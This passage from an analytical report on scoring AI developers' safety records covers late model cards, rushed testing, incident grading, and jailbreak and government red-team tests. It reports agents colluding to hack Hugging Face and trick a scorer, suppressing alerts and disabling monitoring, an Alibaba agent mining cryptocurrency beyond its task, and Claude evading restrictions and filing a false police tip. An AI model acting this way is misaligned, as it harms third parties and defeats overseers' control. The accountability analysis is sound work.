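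The wording of OpenAI's promises gives it some defence. It promised to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments, but didn't specify that these would include the tier. It may have recorded the tiers in a report that the public has not seen. A court might accept these arguments, but for a scorecard, "card on time, loss-of-control tier missing" describes the release better than "kept" or "broken".

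### Reports of shortened testing

A company can publish a complete card on time and still have rushed the tests it reports. Most of the public evidence of rushed testing concerns OpenAI and comes from two newspaper investigations.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

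The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from months. Eight people familiar with the company's testing told the newspaper that testers of GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of o3 were getting less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests.

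The Financial Times also found that testers often worked on an earlier version of a model than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. This resembles the problem with Deep Think, except that outsiders can't see the earlier versions.

This evidence is much harder for a grader to use than a missing card. The sources are unnamed because they could lose their jobs, so nobody outside the newspapers can question them or check whether their colleagues agreed. The two accounts support each other, and OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. But if a scorecard deducted points for every leak, a company whose staff never talk to journalists would look more careful than it is.

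Even reliable dates would not show whether a launch was rushed, because no scorecard has a standard for how long testing should take. Six months may have been necessary for GPT-4, when many of the tests were new, but may be excessive for a small update to a familiar model. Automated tests can finish in hours, but it is harder to hurry work such as having experts look for unexpected abilities. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that a short schedule harms this kind of work most.

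Graders could more easily judge whether a launch was rushed if companies published when each group of testers received the model, which version it received and when it finished. The British parliamentarians asked Google for part of this when they requested the exact timelines of outside tests. Graders would still have to decide how much time was enough, but they could compare companies and notice when one company's test periods were shrinking. Even a single date can be useful. Google admitted that the UK institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after launch, which means any findings came too late to affect Google's decision to release the model.

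### How much a missing card matters

Some observers consider these lapses minor. A late model card does not make the model more dangerous, and Google did eventually publish its test results. On this view, a scorecard should give most of its points for having strong safeguards and holding back unsafe models.

The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI. In late September 2026, two weeks after the complaint about Astra's missing tiers, OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). A model that exceeds its authorization poses the kind of loss-of-control risk that OpenAI had failed to assign to a tier. The company evidently took that risk seriously enough to cancel a launch, even though its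 documentation was incomplete.

Others see a missing card as a warning of wider problems. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that companies that can't fulfil "even their most basic safety and transparency commitments" are clearly releasing models too quickly. Publishing a card is much easier than delaying a launch, so a company that fails to publish one might well also fail to delay a launch when it should.

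xAI's record fits this argument. It published its framework six months late and its Grok 4 card six weeks late, and about a week after that card it released Grok Code Fast 1 in spite of its own limit on lying. Google's record fits in a narrower way, since its lapse with Gemini 2.5 Pro preceded a similar one with Deep Think. That suggests that careless documentation may predict more careless documentation, but it reveals little about harder promises.

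Anthropic is a counterexample. Transformer named it among the companies that, unlike Google, released system cards with their models, yet Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI's record is mixed, so these four companies do not establish a pattern. A proper test would compare how punctually companies documented their launches with how often they later kept their if-then commitments, but too few of those commitments have come due.

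A better reason to take missing cards seriously, and one that doesn't depend on predicting anything, is that they deprive graders of much of the evidence needed to check a company's other promises. As Transformer argued about Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a card the public has no idea whether the company ran any safety evaluations. A missing card for the most capable model on the market should therefore lower a company's grade far more than one for a model like GPT-4.1, and the deduction for a delay should grow the longer people use the model without the information. Deductions should also be larger for repeated lapses, because after Gemini 2.5 Pro Google knew that outsiders expected the results at launch.

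## Incidents as evidence about a developer

A scorecard needs a record of incidents to grade what actually happened. A company can publish a complete system card on launch day and still sell a product that hurts people, or skip the card without any harm resulting. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute added an indicator for this purpose, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", to its index.

For each company, the institute lists publicly reported cases in which an AI product caused serious harm or could have done so. It then describes how the company responded, including whether it disclosed the incident openly and took corrective action.

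Each reviewer gives the Current Harms domain a single letter grade, which covers this indicator and eight others, including safety tests, watermarking and user privacy. On the institute's scale, an A means "no meaningful safety failures", a B allows "rare moderate failures" and a C allows occasional ones. A D means frequent failures and "poorly controlled" serious harms, and an F means widespread failures and "uncontrolled" serious harms.

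Words such as "rare" and "frequent" are hard to apply without knowing how many people use a product, and the scale gives no guidance on that. It also doesn't cover a company's response, even though that is half of the new indicator. A reviewer who wants to reward a company for admitting a problem quickly has to decide alone how much credit to give.

The institute's list also mixes data security failures with harm done by models. Its entry for Mistral concerns hackers who stole 450 repositories of the company's source code and training data. DeepSeek's entry includes a database that the company left open to anyone on the internet, exposing more than a million records, including users' chats. These cases are evidence about how the companies protect data, but not about how their models behave. A grader should separate the two kinds of incident before comparing companies.

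For each remaining case, a grader needs to know how serious it was, how strong the evidence is, how responsible the developer was and what the developer did next. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so two of the four incidents below happened too late to be included in its July edition.

### Grok's sexualised images

In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Future of Life Institute cites a Bloomberg report that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period. It also cites researchers who estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. The second estimate is roughly 9,000 images an hour, so the two counts are broadly consistent, although they may define the images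 differently.

Sexual images of children are a serious harm at any number, so a grader does not need a more precise count. The evidence is also unusually good because much of the material was public, and outsiders could count it without xAI's help or a court ruling.

xAI's first reply, on 4 January, put the responsibility on users. It warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Users did type the requests, and some of them may have committed crimes. But xAI built the model and decided what it would refuse.

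In its second reply, on 15 January, xAI announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This makes the first reply look weaker, because if xAI could introduce such measures within two weeks of the outcry, it could probably have introduced them before. Later investigations found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

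A grader should count this incident in full and give xAI very little credit for its response, because the company blamed its users before it acted and its fix had an obvious workaround. Three teenagers have since filed a class action alleging that Grok used photos of them to produce child sexual abuse material. A grader can leave that claim to the court, because the reasons for marking xAI down do not depend on it.

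### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only inside the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

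The actual damage appears to have been limited. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents obtained "limited private data" from Hugging Face, along with credentials for some of its systems. OpenAI's customers lost nothing. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. The potential damage was much greater, since a victim with weaker defences might not have noticed the intrusion. The institute's indicator also covers potential harm, so the incident would qualify on that basis alone.

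The basic facts are in little doubt because OpenAI admitted them, writing that the incident "should never have occurred". METR's investigation adds some independent confirmation, though OpenAI set the terms. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to run the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the investigation. METR said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

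A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called those terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. This seems a reasonable goal for serious incidents, but for a scorecard, the published evidence is already enough to establish that the attack happened and that OpenAI's agents carried it out.

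OpenAI is almost entirely responsible. No customer had asked for anything, and OpenAI was running the agents with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its internal teams had also seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were.

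OpenAI responded much better once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to the attack on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July. By the end of August it had published a technical report and introduced new rules. One is that staff are now expected to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

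California's lawsuit goes further than OpenAI's admission. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged practices. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

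A grader can deduct points for the break-in now, since OpenAI accepts that it happened and that the company missed early signs. The deduction does not depend on whether OpenAI deceived anyone, which the court has not decided. Nor does it depend on the dispute over whether the unreleased model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, because an incident can be serious even if it triggers none of the company's commitments.

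### Alibaba's training agent

While researchers at Alibaba were training an agent called ROME, it probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the company's computing power to mining cryptocurrency, according to the Future of Life Institute. Nobody had asked it to do any of this. The researchers reported the incident themselves in a 2025 paper about their training system.

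The known harm was small and fell on Alibaba, which paid for the computing power. The behaviour is still worrying because, as in the Hugging Face attack, an agent used resources outside its task without permission. Alibaba ran both the training and the computers, so no one else shares the responsibility.

An admission like this is good evidence that the event took place, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing story about its own model. But outsiders have only Alibaba's account of how far the agent got and whether it did anything else.

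The index's reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" the incident, which may be slightly generous. Alibaba deserves more credit for publishing the case than for catching it, because its general security worked better than its supervision of the agent. A firewall flagged the unusual traffic, and the research team connected it to the training only afterwards.

The institute's entry for Alibaba also describes emergency drills and a tested ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours. It cites the company survey as its source, but Alibaba did not answer the 2026 survey. The passage may come from an earlier edition or belong to another company, so a grader should not use it to judge Alibaba's incident response until the institute clarifies where it came from.

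### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

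A case from July shows why the word "minimal" should be used carefully. As Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no damage. If an officer had followed it up, it could have wasted an investigator's time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

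Anthropic was responsible for these actions, just as OpenAI and Alibaba were for theirs, because Claude was running in Anthropic's own tests and internal work. Suspending internet access was a substantial step, and Anthropic reported actions that outsiders might never have traced to it. But it took about two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

A grader should therefore deduct some points for the incidents, and a few more for the delay, before giving Anthropic credit for publishing. The incidents were much less severe than the Grok images. They were also less severe than the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents worked for days to break into another company.

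### Wrongful-death lawsuits

In those four cases, the model clearly did what was at issue. It is much harder to determine how a chatbot contributed to a person's death, if it did. A grader has to ask whether the conversations took place as the family describes them, whether they made the death more likely, and whether the company could have prevented this with reasonable safeguards.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, are suing OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, they allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death and that OpenAI deliberately removed safety protections in the weeks and months before it. They cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. A grader who has the different versions of the Model Spec can check whether the wording became weaker, and can count that finding without waiting for the court to decide whether ChatGPT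 contributed to the death.

In some cases, the parties also dispute which company is responsible. Megan Garcia sued both Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service founded by former Google employees. In her lawsuit, Garcia called Google a "co-creator" because it had contributed money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models. The companies settled her case and four similar ones in 2026, so no court decided how much responsibility Google had.

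The institute lists the Garcia case under Google DeepMind, and reviewers mentioned the Character.AI lawsuits when explaining the company's grade. A fairer record would assign most of any deduction to Character.AI, which isn't in the index, and only a small part to Google. A lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas concerns Google's own chatbot, Gemini. If a court accepts his claims, Google could not blame another developer. Google responded that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. That is relevant, but a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline and still make things worse in the rest of the conversation.

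### Claude and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The Future of Life Institute cites Washington Post reporting that suggested Claude may have been involved in targeting the school. The US military used Claude, which Anthropic supplied through the software company Palantir, within the Maven Smart System.

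Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved, and the US military was still investigating when the institute compiled its evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said when asked about the company's possible role that he did not know how the military had used Claude. He said the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

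This is the most severe event in the institute's record, but its link to Claude is among the weakest. Even if the military used Claude in the campaign, it may not have used Claude to select this target. If it did, the error might still have come from old data or an officer's decision. A grader who deducted points for the 175 deaths would be treating all these uncertainties as settled.

Ignoring the case would also be a mistake, because Anthropic chose to supply a model for military use and its chief executive admits that he did not know what the military did with it. A grader can now ask whether Anthropic should have required records of how the military used Claude, or a right to learn about serious errors. Final approval by a human does not fully address the concern, because people who approve many targets quickly may rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

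The report also appears twice in the same domain, under major incidents and under military use. Reviewers cited the link when they criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". The institute warns that some of its military evidence is contested, but a scorecard should still list an unconfirmed report only once. The best entry for now would be "link unconfirmed; no deduction for the strike", with a separate judgement on Anthropic's oversight of its military customers.

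### Allegations, settlements, verdicts and admissions

The institute does not tell its reviewers how much an allegation should count compared with a verdict. These proportions are one possible rule:

| Level of proof | What a grader learns | Suggested share of the full deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Someone has made a specific claim | None yet, but the scorecard lists the case as open |
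| Settlement | The parties ended the case without a ruling | A quarter |
| Verdict | A judge or jury accepted the claim after hearing both sides | All of it, for what the court actually decided |
| Admission | The company accepts the facts | All of it, before any credit for its response |

Suppose the full deduction for a death caused by a chatbot is eight points. The company would lose nothing when the family sued, two points if the parties settled, and eight if the family won in court. Deducting a quarter of the points for a settlement is a compromise. Companies sometimes settle claims they could have defeated, because a trial is expensive and unpleasant for everyone involved. But if settlements carried no deduction, a rich company could avoid losing points by settling every case before trial.

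Even a public official's allegations are one side's account, though giving them no weight may seem too lenient. An attorney general can often obtain internal documents that a family cannot, so a state lawsuit may deserve closer attention. Florida's attorney general, for example, accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). According to Boone, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before California sued over Hugging Face, but any of these lawsuits that rest on the same evidence should not be counted as independent confirmation.

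Court cases can also take years, and in the meantime a company would look better than it should. The list of open cases partly solves this by showing readers what might change the grade. Evidence that becomes public during a case can count whoever wins. For example, if a court unseals an email in which an executive rejects a safety measure, the email is evidence about the company's conduct.

Although a New Mexico jury's verdict against Meta is strong proof of misconduct by the company, it does little to show that Meta's AI caused harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and had put children at risk, and ordered it to pay $375 million. At $5,000 per violation, that is 75,000 violations. One of the index's reviewers cited the finding in the Current Harms domain. However, Meta had asked the court before the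 trial to bar any mention of its AI chatbots, and the state's description of the verdict refers to Meta's platforms in general.

Companies often admit to less than their critics accuse them of. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police, but OpenAI only banned the account, and the attacker opened another. OpenAI at first defended its decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. A grader can treat the apology and the new criteria as an admission that OpenAI's rule for warning the police was inadequate, but not that ChatGPT caused the attack.

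### Companies with more users have more incidents

Even if every incident could be proved, counting incidents would favour small companies. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, some of them will be in crisis or planning a crime at any given time. A rival with few users could be much more dangerous and still have fewer incidents.

The usual remedy is to divide by the number of users. Suppose Calder, the invented company from earlier, has 800 million users and a smaller invented rival, Marlow, has 50 million:

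| Company | Users | Serious incidents in a year | Incidents per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | 800 million | 24 | 3 |
| Marlow | 50 million | 4 | 8 |

Calder has six times as many incidents as Marlow, but Marlow's incident rate is almost three times as high. Someone who chose a chatbot by the raw counts would wrongly pick Marlow.

Marlow's four incidents are too few to estimate its rate precisely. If they occurred independently, a standard 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 2 to 20 per hundred million users, and Calder's from about 1.9 to 4.5. The ranges overlap, so Marlow's higher rate may be due to chance. A scorecard should publish the range with the rate, or combine several years of data.

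A grading scheme also has to define what counts as one incident. The institute gives Grok's millions of images a single entry but lists several of the lawsuits against OpenAI separately, so xAI would score better than OpenAI on a simple count of entries. Graders could avoid this by counting the people harmed where they can, or by first sorting incidents by severity, as some investors' ratings do.

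Dividing the number of incidents by the number of users makes no sense for the Hugging Face attack or Alibaba's mining agent, since neither involved a user. The number of hours that agents ran with access to real systems would be a better denominator, but companies would have to publish it. A catastrophe should count in full whatever the denominator. If a model helped someone kill thousands of people, a grader should not treat the developer more leniently because it had a billion other customers.

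### Companies that report their own failures look worse

The public knows about Alibaba's mining agent because Alibaba's researchers wrote about it. Anthropic similarly disclosed in 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Critics said the report lacked the technical detail other security experts needed to check it. Still, a company that never looked for such misuse would have a cleaner record because it would have had nothing to report.

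METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI therefore has a point when it objects to being singled out, although most of those cases are probably less serious than an attack on another company.

A company's self-reporting can also be used against it in court. In his lawsuit, Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He is entitled to use this evidence, but other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. METR acknowledged a similar risk, that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators. It said this had influenced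 its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

Graders can reduce the problem by scoring the incident and the disclosure separately. They could give back up to half of the deduction if a company found the failure itself, reported it promptly and let outsiders check its account. With the full reduction, an honest company would lose four points for an eight-point incident. A company that hid the same incident would lose eight if someone exposed it and nothing otherwise, so it would still lose fewer points on average by hiding it whenever the chance of exposure was below 50%. Doubling the deduction for concealment to 16 points would lower that threshold to 25%.

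Under this rule, Alibaba would get back some of its points, but less than the full half, because no outsider has checked its account. Anthropic would lose part of its credit because of the two-month delay. OpenAI's case is less straightforward. It was open about its role and invited investigators in, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so staying silent would have been risky.

Companies might try to exploit such a rule by publishing many trivial failures and withholding serious ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If graders knew how many agent runs a company had examined and what it had found, they could tell a clean record from one that nobody had checked. If a company doesn't publish this information, a scorecard should show "unknown" rather than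 zero.

### Uneven press coverage

Most incident records start from news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels events as incidents or hazards based on press articles. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, by type and severity. Sorting makes the reports easier to compare, but incidents that nobody reported are still missing. Documented incidents are increasing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though part of the increase could come from people paying closer attention.

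Coverage also differs from country to country. The institute's entries for OpenAI and Google draw on lawsuits that American and British newspapers covered in detail. Its entry for Z.ai, a Chinese developer, contains only a Chinese government cybersecurity centre's accusation that Z.ai's chatbot collected more personal information than users had authorised. Z.ai may well have a better record than OpenAI, but it may also have caused harm that Chinese media did not report or that English-speaking researchers did not find. American families can sue a chatbot company and attract national coverage more easily than families in some other countries.

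The institute tries to apply the same search procedure and standards of evidence to every company, but the results can still be unequal if most of the sources are in English. A better search would include local-language news, court records and regulators' notices in each company's main markets.

Graders could also estimate how many incidents they are missing. Suppose an English-language search finds ten incidents at a company, a Chinese-language search finds eight, and four appear in both. The English search found half of the incidents that the Chinese search found, so it probably found about half of all the incidents. That implies a total of about 20. The two searches together found 14, so about six are still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

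This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. They rarely are, because a major scandal will appear in both languages, so the true number of missing incidents will usually be higher than the estimate. Even a rough estimate would be useful to readers, because "14 found, at least 20 likely" is a very different record from "14 found after a nearly complete search". If the searches find almost nothing in common, the estimate is unreliable, and the grader should report that there is too little information to compare the company with the others.

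## Outside tests of safeguards and reviews from inside companies

Graders can check a company's conduct without waiting for something to go wrong and be reported. Researchers can attack the company's safeguards and count how often they get through, and reviewers the company lets in can compare its claims with its internal data.

### The same attacks on four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared how well four leading models resist jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,500 jailbreaks that the group built by combining mostly public techniques. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

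The researchers used the jailbreaks to ask for help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. After two rounds of screening on small samples, they ran the most successful jailbreaks on all 72 requests in an area. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 54 of those requests (75%).

xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro both did badly. The random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, and the tester's set contained 385 and 231. Neither set contained any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that someone with its tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 to find one for Gemini. For the other two models, according to the group's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026),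 the search would probably cost more than $14,000, if there is anything to find. Most attackers don't have FAR.AI's software, so these figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

The test conditions were nearly equal. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three models, and it first screened Claude and GPT at medium reasoning but Grok and Gemini at high. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have worked against Claude and GPT, the two models that did best.

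A universal jailbreak could exist even when the count is zero. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, a standard 95% interval for the true share that work still extends to about 0.4%. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so several hundred thousand of them could work on Claude or GPT without contradicting the result. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which they consider more effective against the best-protected models.

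An AI model judged the answers, and a comparison with human labels on 600 examples showed that it missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The scoring checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct, so some of the "successful" answers may have been useless to an attacker.

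### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did check whether the answers would work. In spring 2026 its staff covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. According to GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence*, released publicly that November, two gave information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave information for attacking the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. GAO confirmed through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the plans were viable.

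The safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but GAO's staff got past them. None of the information was new, but GAO was concerned that the chatbots had turned it into a plan within hours, which would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

Graders can't use these results to rank the companies. GAO labelled the platforms A to D, and Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that GAO assigned both the letters and the two scenarios at random. Even if the platforms were named, it would be hard to compare one that helped plan a bombing with one that helped plan an attack on the grid. A scorecard could record that all four failed, but this would lower every company's marks without changing their ranking.

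GAO's results for Claude and ChatGPT seem to contradict FAR.AI's, probably more because the tasks differed than because the models did. GAO tested older models, since neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available in the spring, and this may explain part of the difference. But FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the models they replaced, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GAO's staff needed to succeed only once and could spend hours trying, whereas each of FAR.AI's fixed jailbreaks had to work on three quarters of the requests in an area. Someone planning a single attack is in GAO's position. A good result on FAR.AI's leaderboard therefore means that a model resists low-effort, reusable attacks, but a patient attacker may still get through.

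### Safeguards on paper and under attack

SaferAI's December 2025 scores for risk treatment, the part of a framework that covers safeguards and security, offer a rough comparison between what these four companies had written and how their models did:

| Company | Score for risk treatment | Model tested | Universal jailbreaks, random set | Universal jailbreaks, tester's set | Estimated cost of finding one |
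|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | More than $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 38% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | More than $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| xAI | 5% | Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |

The two columns rank the companies in the same order, which is some evidence that text scores are informative about practice. The evidence is weak, because with four companies and a tie at the top, the orders would match by chance about one time in twelve. The gaps between companies also differ a lot from one column to the other. Google DeepMind is only 11 points behind OpenAI on paper, but its model was at least 50 times cheaper to jailbreak. A reader who saw only the text scores would have expected Google's safeguards to perform much more like OpenAI's than like xAI's.

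Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, starting with those for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised such safeguards in their frameworks. The promises may therefore have led to real protection, although both companies might have built the defences anyway.

It is harder to say whether Google or xAI broke a promise. SaferAI's researchers found no company with a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, so a grader has no figure in the frameworks to compare with 18 or 63 universal jailbreaks. Many of the promised safeguards are also required only once a model is dangerous enough. FAR.AI did not measure how much real help these models could give, which matters because a weak filter is less of a danger on a model that knows little about weapons.

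FAR.AI suggests a different standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model falls below it if it is vulnerable to common attacks that defences already in use at other companies would stop. This is a sensible rule for a scorecard because it doesn't depend on how a company worded its framework. A grader could record "below industry practice" for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 without deciding whether their developers broke any promises.

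### What one day's test can show

Test results go out of date quickly. In the two weeks between FAR.AI's rounds of testing, xAI replaced Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5. In FAR.AI's set, ten jailbreaks for biological weapons were universal on the old model and none were on the new one, but the new model did about as badly or worse in the other four areas. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after FAR.AI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release. A scorecard that cites the leaderboard should give the model's name and the test date.

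An outside test provides stronger evidence when a safeguard fails than when it passes. If a jailbreak works on 54 of 72 requests, the safeguard was inadequate when it was tested, whatever the company says about it. A pass shows only that the safeguard withstood the attacks in the test. Developers could also tune their models to a public benchmark without making them safer in general.

Anthropic and OpenAI each passed with two successive models, and both of xAI's models failed. These repeated results are better evidence about the companies than single results would be, because luck with one release is unlikely to explain them. In August, a test by the security vendor F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest. F5 has a commercial interest in the subject, but it had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over xAI.

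A company's absence from FAR.AI's leaderboard is no reason to assume that its safeguards work. FAR.AI did not test Meta's models, for example. For an investigation published in March 2026, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-olds and collected more than 700 responses from ten popular chatbots. Eight of the ten helped to plan violent attacks, and Meta AI and Perplexity did so almost every time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

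Some failures are very hard to find from outside. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes this as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Outside testers might have found the gap by chance, but people with access to the company's systems had a better chance of finding it and working out how long it had lasted.

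### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), a long document about the risks of its own models. Anthropic also argues there that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, having previously rated it "very low". The argument consists of eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Other claims concern whether Anthropic could limit the harm if it were wrong.

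METR staff read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

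The reason for agreeing matters because limited capabilities are a temporary protection. METR had already cited them a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic's safeguards might also protect people from the next model, but if the risk is low mainly because current models have weak capabilities, Anthropic will need a new argument that the next model's risk is low.

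The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A grader with only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

This was still a fairly light review. METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's document and could not look around inside the company. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any of their conclusions. The veto hardly weakens a verdict this unfavourable, though it would have been a reason for some suspicion if the review had praised the company.

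### A grade for the evidence behind a claim

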